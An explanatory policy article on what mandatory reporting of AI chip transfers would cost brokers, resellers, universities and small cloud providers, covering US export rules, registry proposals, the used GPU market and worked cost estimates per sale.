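# What AI chip transfer reporting would cost legitimate buyers and resellers

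## What would owners have to report when AI chips change hands?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200. Buyers mostly get the chips already mounted in servers, often eight to a machine. A server that no longer suits its first owner can still be useful to someone else, so the chips change hands. For example, a cloud company might sell its old machines to a broker, a lender might repossess a rack from a start-up that has stopped paying, or a university might pass a cluster on to another university.

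Several proposals would require the parties to file a transfer report with a government when AI chips change hands, stating which chips were transferred, between whom, when and where. Most filers would be lawful businesses or institutions. They include brokers, who match sellers with buyers of used hardware and often never handle it, and asset disposition firms, which collect retired IT equipment, wipe its data and resell or recycle it. Universities and small cloud providers, which rent out AI computing on a far smaller scale than Amazon or Microsoft, would also have to file. The cost to them would depend on details that the proposals tend to leave open, especially who files, which events count and how much information is required about each chip.

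### Why governments want to know who holds a chip

The main reason is export control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has been tightening restrictions on advanced chips for China since October 2022. A chip that leaves the United States lawfully can still reach China through a later resale, which officials call diversion. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) described Malaysia to the Commerce Secretary as a high-risk point for diversion and asked the department to help Malaysian officials identify the real owners of the country's many new data centre companies.

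Malaysia shows how missing records can make chip controls hard to enforce. Since July 2025 it has required permits for high-performance US AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). On 1 December 2026 CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of chip customers in the country.

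A buyer's name and address may not be enough either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese for this purpose. The seller therefore has to trace the buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent, and anyone using transfer reports to catch evasion needs them to include the same information.

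Reporting also has a more ambitious aim, which has less to do with smuggling. A government that knows where the chips are can estimate which organisations are able to train the most powerful models, and could later base other rules on that information.

### The registry proposals

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a chip registry in a 2023 paper on smuggling for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Girish Sastry and colleagues took up the idea in a 2024 paper on governing AI through computing power, calling for reports from producers, sellers and resellers. Including resellers would extend the duty beyond the manufacturer to the secondary market, the trade in chips and servers after their first sale. A 2025 paper on verifying international agreements about AI suggested that states that had agreed to limit AI development could use an ownership registry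 to check on one another.

In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a report from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Cheng (2024) expected a US scheme to require manufacturers to register the chips they make and later holders to report transfers. Cheng thought registration by manufacturers would be easy to run, because Nvidia and AMD held more than 95 per cent of the market and the government would need to deal with only two or three companies.

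Reporting is harder to require for transfers. US law has precedents for making American organisations report when they transfer defence articles and military technology. Cheng found no precedent for requiring reports of transfers between two foreign organisations, and thought the United States would have to stretch its foreign direct product rule to do so. That rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The United States would back the requirement by threatening to exclude violators from American supply chains, and Cheng expected allies to object.

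Cheng judged that the policy would do minimal harm to innovation and Western competitiveness, arguing that registration alone would not reduce innovation because it forbids nothing, though it would make later restrictions easier to impose. Cheng counted strain on an underfunded BIS, diplomatic friction and worries about government overreach among the drawbacks. The report's summary does not estimate how much staff time, software or legal advice a buyer or reseller would need.

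That omission weakens the conclusion for this group of firms, because a duty can be expensive even if it forbids nothing. The low overhead that Cheng describes is for registration by two or three manufacturers. It does not carry over to transfer reports, which every broker, university and recycler with a server to sell would have to file. Cheng may still be right that the effect on innovation as a whole would be very small, but a cost that is negligible for the AI industry could still determine whether a five-person broker deals in AI chips.

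### What the law requires as of December 2026

The closest thing to a transfer report now in force comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim final rule took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, but the agency is still collecting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule refers to AI chips as "super intelligence" or SI semiconductors because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in such documents.

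BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to, or transfer them within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. It waives the licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided that reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor (whoever sends the chips or hands them over) files these reports, not the buyer.

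A broker in Singapore who sells a used H100 server to a Singaporean company needs a licence. If the customer is the local subsidiary of an American company, the broker can skip the licence but has to report the sale. The rule therefore covers used chips, and it can require a foreign seller to report a sale to a foreign subsidiary, which is fairly close to the arrangement for which Cheng found no precedent. BIS made reporting a condition of avoiding the licence, so a seller who would otherwise wait for a licence decision may well welcome it.

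It is less settled what information owners must report and how often. The rule's summary mentions only "certain reporting requirements". For details, the Bureau of Industry and Security directs exporters to instructions on its website, under the heading "Exclusion Note Submission", and warns that the instructions may change. The information required and the frequency of reporting most affect the cost of filing, so the only current US example is a poor basis for estimating that cost.

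The same rule also controls remote access. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the operations. Nvidia's published speed for the H100, about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but EconoTimes notes that this exemption also has a reporting condition. The required report covers what the chips do for a customer, so it can be triggered even when no chips change hands.

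Other duties apply at other points in a chip's life. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) imposed checks and reporting requirements on the factories that make and package chips, well before any resale. Before the November rule, the Bureau already required exporters to file reports after shipping certain high-performance computers to a listed group of countries. Makers and exporters mostly have compliance staff, but a recycler clearing out a university machine room usually has none.

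### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a different reporting requirement in the Chip Security Act. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would have required exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location. It would also have required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had left its declared location, gone to another user or been tampered with.

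The Act was still a proposal in late June 2026, when Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to a larger bill before the House Rules Committee. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Commerce Secretary first study the available security mechanisms, then propose regulations within 270 days and finish them within a year. The final rule "may include a reporting requirement", whereas the earlier draft required one.

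Even if the Secretary used that permission, a report would be triggered only when a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to someone barred from having it, so an ordinary lawful resale would not trigger one. A clause in Huizenga comes closer to a registry. It would let the Secretary keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip, and require those who sell, distribute or export chips to foreign countries to supply the information. That power is also optional, but the Secretary could use it to build most of what the registry proposals describe, at least for chips abroad.

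### Resale inside the United States

None of these texts requires a report when a broker in Texas sells a server to a university in Ohio. The November rule covers exports, reexports and "in-country transfers", which the export regulations define as changes of user or use within a foreign country. Under a clause in Huizenga, nothing in the amendment directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. Malaysia's permits likewise apply to chips leaving or crossing the country. By law, an American seller must refuse a sale if they know the buyer is about to export the chips illegally, but there is no required form for ordinary domestic sales.

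A general duty to report domestic transfers would therefore be new, and it would apply to firms that have never needed an export compliance department.

### Which events might count

"Transfer" sounds simpler than it is. It can cover any change in who owns or holds a chip, and a rule-writer would have to decide on at least these cases:

- An outright sale of a chip or a server, which any version of the duty would count.
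- A sale through a broker who never takes possession. The chips change owner once, yet the seller and the broker could each plausibly owe the report, and the broker may never see a serial number.
- A lease, and the return of the machines when it ends. The holder changes twice and the owner not at all.
- A repossession. The lender becomes the holder, while the borrower, who knows what is in the racks, has little reason to help with the paperwork.
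- A donation, for instance from a company to a university.
- A warranty exchange, in which the manufacturer takes back a failed chip and sends another with a different serial number.
- Scrapping. There is no new holder to name, but without these reports a registry would fill up with chips that no longer exist.
- The sale of a whole company or data centre. The chips stay bolted in place while their ultimate owner changes, which under a rule based on headquarters can matter more than the sale of a single server.

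Two common events fall outside the definition. The first is moving a server between an owner's sites, which changes the chips' location but not who holds them. A government that wanted current locations would need a separate requirement to report these moves. The second is renting out computing time over the internet, because no hardware changes hands. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that such services were not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position but does not make a rental a transfer.

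### Three designs for a transfer report

No legislature has settled on a form, so estimating its cost requires assuming one. The three designs below are simplified versions of what the proposals and existing export rules suggest, and none is the text of a bill. In each design, the party giving up the chips files the report. The quarterly period for the batch notice is an assumption.

| | Batch notice | Serial-level report | Verified report |
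|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | One filing a quarter | One filing per transfer | One filing per transfer |
| Chips | Models and quantities | Model and serial number of every chip | Model and serial number of every chip |
| Parties | Names | Names | Names, plus the buyer's confirmed identity and owners |
| Event | Not itemised | Type and date | Type and date |
| Place | Not stated | New location of the chips | New location of the chips |
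| Checks before delivery | None | None | Buyer's identity and ownership, up to the ultimate parent |

Suppose a broker sells eight servers, each with eight H100s, to three buyers in one quarter. With a batch notice, the broker submits a single filing with three lines. Serial-level reporting requires three filings that together list 64 serial numbers and three addresses, and someone has to get the serial numbers off the hardware or out of its management software. Verified reports require all of that, and the broker also has to establish who owns each buyer before the servers leave the warehouse, which can delay a sale if a buyer is slow to answer.

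The serial-level report is the closest of the three to a true registry. If inspectors find a smuggled H100, they can use its serial number to identify the last holder on record, whereas a batch notice would only show that somebody once sold 64 chips of that model. The record that Huizenga would permit, with a location and an end user for each chip, needs roughly this level of detail.

BIS already expects exporters to do much of what the verified report would require, though the report looks extreme for a used server. The May 2026 guidance makes the buyer's ultimate parent decisive, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers sales of certain chips to China, calls for know-your-customer checks. Under an earlier licence exception from 2025, summarised by JD Supra, the final recipient had to supply a certification, which was due at BIS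 within 30 days of the export. Any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, also needed advance notification. Shifting part of the paperwork to the buyer in this way would spare the broker some effort, but universities and small cloud providers would then have paperwork to do each time they bought chips, as well as when they sold them.

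## How does the market for used AI chips work?

The number of reports filed for a used server would depend on how many firms own it between its first data centre and the recycler. Whether those firms could absorb the cost of reporting depends on how much they earn from each sale and how quickly they can sell. For example, a large cloud company might now want to replace a server with eight H100s that it bought in 2023.

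### From the first owner to the last

Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* traces most of the supply to large cloud companies replacing older machines. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes.) The rest comes from businesses closing AI projects and Bitcoin miners leaving the GPU business. Philpot is marketing director of Luxor, which serves Bitcoin miners, so some of Luxor's customers may have chips to sell.

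The cloud company can sell the server outright to an asset disposition firm, which takes title and bears the loss if prices fall before it finds a buyer. Some owners instead keep title and let the firm sell on their behalf for a share of the proceeds. If a broker arranges the sale, title passes directly from the cloud company to the buyer, so ownership changes only once. Ownership changes twice when a firm buys and resells the server, which would require two reports under most versions of a reporting duty.

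Online marketplaces have begun to do the work of brokers. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* describes one where a buyer specifies the hardware, dealers reply with firm quotes, and the seller receives the money only after delivery. Compute Exchange, a marketplace for rented computing, opened a similar service for used chips in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

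A reseller has to test a server before selling it as "refurbished". A "used" server is sold as is, at the buyer's risk. To learn how long and how hot a server has run, buyers largely depend on whatever logs the previous owner kept. Philpot reports that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones. If those are points of a new chip's price, and a new chip costs $30,000 (an assumption), the gap is $4,500 to $7,500 a chip, or $36,000 to $60,000 for an eight-chip server. The reseller has to cover testing, transport and warranty repairs out of that sum. It also has to cover replacement memory and drives, which became much more expensive from late 2025.

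Brokers' commissions are harder to find. Stoa, which competes with brokers, advertises an example order of eight new H100 servers at $1.95 million, compared with $2.1 million through private channels. The difference would be about 7 per cent of the private price, but both figures come from Stoa's sales pitch.

Warranties tend to end at the first resale. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a compilation by an AI consultancy for drug companies, reports that ServerMonkey gives a one-year warranty on most servers, while Alta Technologies gives 90 days on most listings and offers some end users three years. Neither reseller lets the buyer transfer the warranty. Nvidia publishes no standard warranty period for its data centre chips, so a buyer has to check the warranty on each unit.

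*Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) estimates that roughly 9 per cent of data centre GPUs fail each year, a figure that comes from Meta's experience of training a large model. At that rate, a small cloud provider with 64 chips would lose about six a year. If a rule counted warranty exchanges as transfers, each replacement could require a report.

Small cloud providers are the main buyers. According to Philpot, a used H100 server costs $150,000 to $180,000, while a new B300 server, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, costs about $500,000. Philpot thinks this difference determines whether many of these providers can build capacity at all. Universities more often buy the older A100, which is still good enough for running or adapting smaller models.

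Machines that nobody can repair or resell go to a recycler for their copper and other materials. Harrison, in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, concedes that resale sometimes brings in less than disposal costs. This is somewhat more credible because Harrison works for HOBI, a disposition firm that sells resale services. Harrison also warns that value drops steeply after 90 days in storage, but HOBI has an interest in hurrying its customers.

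### What a used chip costs

Almost every published price is an asking price, a broker's indicative range or an estimate from a firm with something to sell. IntuitionLabs could not retrieve eBay's record of completed sales because the site blocked access, and concluded that the available quotes cannot support claims about the whole market.

Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) comes closest to using real sales, because it combines public listings with Barkr's own transaction data. Barkr sells collateral valuations to lenders, so it gains if lenders grow comfortable accepting chips as collateral. Compute Exchange's chief executive also founded Silicon Data, which sells GPU price data. Standard Mobile Company, which published *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), is a hardware dealer.

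A chip's form also affects its price. A PCIe card plugs into an ordinary server slot, whereas an SXM module fits only a special board that usually holds eight of them.

| Source | Date | A100 | H100 | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkr | April 2026 | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000–30,000 | Listings combined with its own sales data |
| Philpot | Early 2026 | $7,800–18,900 | $18,750–22,500 (an eighth of a server) | Mostly asking prices |
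| Compute Exchange, quoted by IntuitionLabs | Third quarter of 2026 | $7,000–9,500 (80 GB) | $16,000–20,000 (PCIe); $22,000–27,000 (SXM) | Indicative range from supplier quotes |
| Stoa | 2026 | $9,490 (80 GB) | $25,860 (SXM) | Price displayed by a marketplace |
| Harrison | Undated | – | $15,000–20,000 | Second-hand report |
| Standard Mobile Company | April 2026 | $2,800–4,500 | – | Dealer's estimate |

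Barkr's and Philpot's H100 prices are hard to reconcile. Eight chips at Barkr's price cost $200,000 to $240,000 without the rest of the server, yet Philpot prices the whole server at no more than $180,000. Part of the gap may exist because listings include sellers who have not yet had to lower their price, and Philpot warns that private deals can close well below public quotes. At Compute Exchange's later range for SXM modules, eight cost $176,000 to $216,000. A reasonable working assumption for an eight-H100 server is therefore $150,000 to $220,000, though the upper half of that range is less certain.

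Reported prices for A100s vary more. Philpot found a used board with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, less than $2,000 a chip, and a single 80-gigabyte card listed at $18,900. Memory size, form and condition explain some of this gap, but not the claim in 虎嗅网's *AI“循环融资”越来越仰赖一件事* (2026), a Chinese business report from August, that A100s still trade at close to full price.

Prices for newer chips are even less certain. Stoa displays $33,850 for the H200, which is an H100 with more memory, and $43,860 for the B200. Barkr thought an H200 might fetch twice as much as an H100, but on Stoa's figures it costs about 31 per cent more. *What does a B300 cost?*, a newsletter article on the trade, attributes the wide spread in prices across B200 and B300 deals to buyers not knowing what others paid.

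Prices in China belong to a separate, mostly illegal market. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found B300 servers priced at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that prices for A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000. A lawful American reseller cannot sell at these prices, but they show how much a diverted server could sell for.

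### Why whole servers sell faster

Used AI chips differ in liquidity, meaning how quickly an owner can sell them at close to the going price. Barkr finds that eight-chip servers sell about four times faster than single PCIe cards. Data centres buy whole servers, while anyone buying a single card must already have a compatible machine. Single SXM modules are probably even harder to sell. IntuitionLabs quotes a forum user who had seen A100 modules sell for as little as $2,500 because most people can't use them. A seller elsewhere was asking $4,500 for the PCIe version.

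Barkr calls its transaction data "initial" and doesn't report the number of sales or how long they took, so "four times faster" could mean one week instead of four, or three months instead of a year. The direction of the effect is believable, but a cost estimate should not rely heavily on its size.

### Chips as collateral for loans

Lenders accept AI chips as security, much as they accept aircraft. In 2023, CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, took out a $2.3 billion loan secured on H100s, which became the model for later loans. Barkr estimates that chips lose 30 to 40 per cent of their list price in the first year and then hold fairly steady for two to four years. Most of these loans therefore last three to five years and require large early repayments.

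Suppose a lender lends $320,000 against a server that lists for $400,000. A year later the server is worth $240,000 to $280,000, so the borrower must have repaid at least $40,000 to $80,000 for the server's value to cover the rest of the loan. The lender also has to guess what the server would bring in a forced sale. Barkr says appraisers often forget to reduce that figure to reflect the Chinese buyers lost to export controls. A reporting duty could reduce the forced-sale price further if it deterred other buyers.

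In the largest deals, though, lenders rely more on rental income than on resale. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, examined credit agreements at the cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, and found that the agreements forbid the borrower to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. The amount these companies can borrow depends on contracted revenue. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to Elon Musk's xAI that lets the lenders take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs and rent it out until they have recovered their money. The chips would then have a new holder without being moved.

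CoreWeave's newest loan shows how much the customer affects the cost of borrowing to buy AI chips. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports that the company is borrowing $4.3 billion over six years to buy chips for a contract with Meta. 中财网's *CoreWeave借Meta芯片抵押获43亿低息贷款 避开垃圾评级高成本* (2026), a Chinese financial report, gives the interest rate as 3.25 percentage points over the benchmark. CoreWeave's own bonds were then yielding about 16.7 per cent. Both debts depend on CoreWeave's business of running Nvidia chips, but Meta's contract backs only the loan.

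Nvidia wants investors to have more confidence in the value of its chips. In August 2026 it announced a $500 billion plan under which firms such as Apollo and Blackstone would finance chip leases. 虎嗅网 reports that Nvidia may cover losses of up to a quarter of a project's cost if the chips lose value faster than expected. *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (The Star, 2026) reports that by October, banks and investors were valuing the chips at less than Nvidia did.

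### Is there enough demand for old chips?

Nvidia points to the secondary market when critics say its chips go out of date too quickly. Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, calls reliance on that market "illusory" in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. A robust secondary market would need enough buyers, new chips arriving slowly enough for those buyers to absorb the old ones, and rental prices that reflect healthy demand.

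Kshirsagar doubts all of this. Nvidia's data centre revenue exceeds $115 billion a year, and the market for older chips is far smaller. Buyers also need power, cooling and skilled staff, and the firms that have these are often the ones trying to sell. Newer chips do more work per watt, so where electricity is scarce, an old chip may not be worth running even if it is free.

Later prices weaken the rental part of the argument. Kshirsagar used rates from December 2025, when an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, and took the small gap as a sign that prices had collapsed towards running costs. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and arranges some deals, but later figures also point to firm demand. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge,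 With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) based its $2.74 figure on completed rentals in mid-October, when the median advertised rate was $3.53. The gap between H100 and A100 prices has also widened on at least one platform, RunPod, which charged $3.29 an hour for an H100 and $1.59 for an A100 in September.

Resale prices also rose. Barkr's index, which tries to hold chip quality constant, rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026. Barkr argues that resale prices no longer follow rental prices, because hourly rental rates were still 60 to 70 per cent below their 2024 peak. But its index climbed from a low of 105.5 in December, during the same months that SemiAnalysis recorded rising rental contract rates. A single shortage pushing up both prices would explain the data at least as well.

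This evidence does not settle Kshirsagar's first two points. A price index reflects only the chips that owners offer for sale, and many owners are not selling. SemiAnalysis found AI companies renewing their H100 rentals, which keeps those machines in use. Philpot expects the hardware now going into data centres to reach the secondary market between 2028 and 2030, in far larger numbers. Today's prices are therefore poor evidence of what a million servers would sell for in 2029, although they are decent evidence of what a broker can get for one this winter.

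Company accounts also differ on how long servers stay useful. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argues for two to three years. Philpot notes, however, that Microsoft rented out servers with V100s, the generation before the A100, until about seven and a half years after the chip's launch. A chip can earn rental income for that long and still have a very low resale price.

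### How many chips change hands each year?

No sound count exists. A rough range has to come from the few published totals, and most of the steps in between are assumptions.

Standard Mobile Company estimates that upgrades in 2025 and 2026 displaced enterprise GPUs worth $4.2 billion on the secondary market, but it doesn't explain how it got that figure. If the total was split evenly between the two years and owners sold every GPU they displaced, annual sales would range from 84,000 chips if all were H100s at $25,000 to 750,000 if all were A100s at the dealer's lowest price of $2,800.

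Nvidia's revenue provides a rough check. Dividing $115 billion by Philpot's average price of $35,000 gives about 3.3 million chips a year. That figure is too high because the revenue includes networking equipment and Nvidia sold fewer chips when today's used ones were new. If owners resell between 2 and 20 per cent of that number each year, which is a guess, they resell 66,000 to 660,000 chips.

A range of 65,000 to 750,000 chips a year worldwide is therefore defensible, though the true number could lie outside it. Compute Exchange says some single requests are for tens of thousands of GPUs, which suggests 65,000 is too low if many such requests end in a sale.

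There would be far fewer transfers than chips sold. If we also assume an average sale of 64 chips, the range implies about 1,000 to 12,000 sales a year, or up to 24,000 transfers if every server passes through a firm that takes title. If the average sale were eight chips, the upper figure would rise to nearly 190,000 transfers.

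## What makes up the cost of one reported sale?

A firm that has to report chip transfers would pay for some things whether or not it sells anything, and for others each time it sells. A simple formula for its annual cost is:

> Annual cost = fixed cost + transfers × (filing time + buyer checks) + chips × capture time + cost of delay + expected cost of errors

Filing, checking buyers and capturing serial numbers all take staff time, which the examples below price at an assumed $70 an hour.

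### What each part covers

The fixed cost covers what a firm needs before it can report any sale, which is legal advice on the rule, record-keeping software and training for whoever files. All three designs impose this cost, though for a batch notice a spreadsheet and an hour with the instructions might be enough. After the November remote access rule, Morrison Foerster advised data centre operators and cloud providers to assess its effect on their customer checks, compliance procedures and contracts. A firm has to pay for that kind of review before its first report.

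Some of the fixed cost recurs when the rules change. In September 2025 BIS published a rule that applied its restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates too. That November it suspended the rule for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. A seller that built an ownership check for this rule has had to follow three announcements in fourteen months and still can't be sure when it will need the check.

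Filing time depends on how often a firm has to file. For a batch notice, "transfers" in the formula is four a year, however much the firm sells. For the other two designs, it depends on which events count. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents US chip makers, asked BIS to confirm that sending a chip away for repair or storage does not require new authorisation. It warned that a stricter reading would interrupt business and add compliance costs. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but transfer reports would raise the same problem. If repairs counted, an owner might have to file twice for a server that went to a workshop and came back.

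Only the verified report requires buyer checks, and their cost depends on how far the filer has to trace the buyer's owners. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, foundries and exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. That takes a wider search than finding where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Even "headquartered" can be unclear, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether it meant the place of incorporation or a looser test with several factors. A clerk could probably find the place of incorporation in a company register, but the looser test might need a lawyer.

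Capture time is the time needed to record one chip's serial number, and it applies to the serial-level and verified reports. Two minutes a chip is a reasonable assumption if the server's management software still works. A recycler with a dead server may have to open it and read the labels, which could take fifteen minutes a chip (also assumed). Recording eight chips would cost $19 in the first case and $140 in the second.

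Delay costs money when the seller has to finish something before delivery, which in these designs means checks on the buyer. The expected cost of errors is the chance of a mistake multiplied by what it would cost. Every design carries some of this risk, but a verified report carries the most because the filer has to vouch for facts about another company.

### How US agencies estimate paperwork

A federal reporting duty would normally come with an official estimate of part of this cost. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal information request unless it displays a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. To get one, an agency has to estimate the request's "burden hours", which the Congressional Research Service (2024) defines as the number of respondents, times the yearly responses from each, times the average time per response. The agency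 can then multiply the hours by the wage of the person filling in the form, though some estimates have been far off, according to *Filling Out Those Federal Forms* (2018), a post by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Suppose 500 firms each filed twelve verified reports a year and spent three hours on each report. The burden would be 18,000 hours a year, or $1.26 million at $70 an hour. All of these inputs are assumptions.

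The official definition of burden in *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, a US government handbook, includes the time respondents need to understand the instructions and to find and compile documents. According to the guide, agencies also estimate capital and other non-labour costs, and separate one-time from recurring costs. In principle, an official estimate could cover the fixed cost, the filing, the buyer checks and the serial numbers.

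The headline dollar figure may still leave out staff time. *The Hidden Cost of Federal Paperwork*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, found that the value of those hours often appears only in supporting documents. Including it brought the annual cost of federal paperwork to at least $276.6 billion, about twice the public figure. A form with an official cost of zero dollars can take thousands of hours to complete.

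A university could learn very little about its own cost from the average cost per report. A large reseller might file hundreds of reports with software that fills in most of the fields, while a university might file one every three years and have to learn the form again each time.

Burden hours also leave out losses beyond the paperwork, such as a delayed sale or a customer lost to a competitor. Similarly, the IRS's *Taxpayer Compliance Burden* counts time spent learning tax law and money paid to preparers, but excludes the economic cost of poor choices about deductions and credits. For a broker, the comparable omission would be a profitable sale it turned down because the reporting looked too risky.

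### What BIS assumes about its own forms

The time estimates below are BIS's own figures for existing filings, taken from its January 2025 due diligence rule and the 9 November 2026 rule that extended the suspension of the affiliates rule. The dollar amounts are based on the assumed rate of $70 an hour.

| Filing | BIS's estimate of time | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic export filing | 3 minutes | $3.50 |
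| Licence exception filing | 5 minutes | $6 |
| Licensing and enforcement filing | 10 minutes | $12 |
| New submission under the January 2025 rule | About 13.6 minutes on average | $16 |
| Licence application | 29.4 minutes in 2025, 29.7 in 2026 | $34–35 |
| Request for removal from a restricted-party list, or a change to the listing | 15 hours | $1,050 |

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected 1,704 additional submissions a year and 385 additional hours of work, which works out to an average of 13.6 minutes per submission. That average is nearly three times the five minutes BIS gave for licence exception filings in the same rule, probably because some of the new submissions require much more information. Chip factories, for example, have to report a designer's name, address and contact, attach a know-your-customer form, and describe each category of controlled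 chip sold to that designer during the quarter.

This is the closest official figure to the cost of a verified report, but it looks too low. Fifteen minutes may be enough to fill in the form once somebody has the answers, but tracing a private company's owners through two or three countries would usually take longer. The average also includes requests from companies to join BIS's lists of approved chip designers and packaging firms, so it doesn't measure the reports alone.

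None of these figures is specific to small firms. BIS prepared no small-business analysis for either rule, because the law did not require one where the agency could skip a formal proposal and public comment. Based on the licence application, half an hour is still a sensible starting assumption for how long a trained person would take to fill in a form from records already to hand. The time for buyer checks needs a separate assumption.

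### One server sold for $165,000

For a reseller selling a used eight-H100 server at $165,000, the middle of the range Philpot gives, a verified report would cost $210 if it took three staff hours at $70 an hour. The filing would take half an hour, recording the eight serial numbers about a quarter of an hour, and checking the buyer the remaining two and a quarter hours.

Suppose the buyer takes seven days to send its ownership documents, and the reseller can't deliver or collect payment until they arrive. If the reseller finances its stock at 12 per cent a year, the wait costs $165,000 × 0.12 × 7/365, or about $380. If used prices are also falling by 2 per cent a month, the server loses roughly $760 in value over the week. The delay then costs about $1,140, more than five times as much as the paperwork.

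| Cost of this sale | Batch notice | Serial-level report | Verified report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | $35 a quarter, shared among all sales | $35 | $35 |
| Serial numbers | – | $19 | $19 |
| Buyer checks | – | – | $156 |
| Seven-day delay | – | – | $1,140 |
| Total before fixed cost and errors | $35 or less | $54 | $1,350 |

The verified report costs about 0.8 per cent of the sale price, and the serial-level report about 0.03 per cent. Each day of waiting costs around $163, so a delay of a day and a third costs as much as three hours of staff work. If prices held steady, a delay would take just under four days to cost that much.

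The price decline is the weakest of these assumptions. Barkr's estimate for a chip's first year works out to a loss of 3 to 4 per cent a month, but Barkr expects much smaller losses after that, and resale prices rose last winter. In a rising market, a reseller that is free to change its price might gain from waiting. If the contract has already fixed the price, the buyer bears the loss from a falling market, because it pays more than the server is worth on delivery. The $380 financing cost remains in each case.

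A week's delay can cost the buyer more than the reseller. Eight H100s rented out at $2.35 an hour each, the rate SemiAnalysis reported for one-year contracts in March, would earn about $3,160 a week before electricity and other running costs. A cloud provider with customers waiting would lose that income. But adding all of it to the reseller's loss would overstate the cost of the delay, because a buyer who pays a week later also keeps the use of its money for that week.

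Waiting for the buyer's ownership documents adds to the cost only if it delays the sale. If the reseller needs ten days to test the server and arrange transport, and the buyer answers within seven, the check adds no delay. A reseller could avoid much of the delay by asking for the documents as soon as the buyer shows interest, though it would sometimes check buyers who then decide not to buy.

An official estimate that counts only burden hours could be much too low. If the 500 firms in the earlier example each sold twelve servers like this one and waited a full week on every sale, the delays would cost them about $6.8 million a year, but the burden-hour estimate would still be $1.26 million.

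A law could remove the delay by letting the reseller deliver first and report afterwards. The 2025 licence exception worked partly like this, with a certification due within 30 days of export. If the reseller could also finish the buyer checks after delivery, the cost in this example would fall from $1,350 to $210, but the buyer would already have the server before the checks were finished.

Requiring approval before each sale would be much more expensive. On the same assumptions, a 30-day wait would cost about $4,900. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, surveyed exporters about BIS licence reviews. The survey went out through three technology trade associations and drew 31 substantive responses, so it is weak evidence of how long a used-server broker would wait.

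### Costs that are hard to price

A broker makes money by knowing who wants to sell and who wants to buy. The seller has to file the transfer report, which names both sides, so a broker that has kept them from learning each other's names would have to tell the seller who the buyer is. The two could then make their next trade without the broker. Disclosure to the government is less of a risk, because the government is unlikely to compete for the business.

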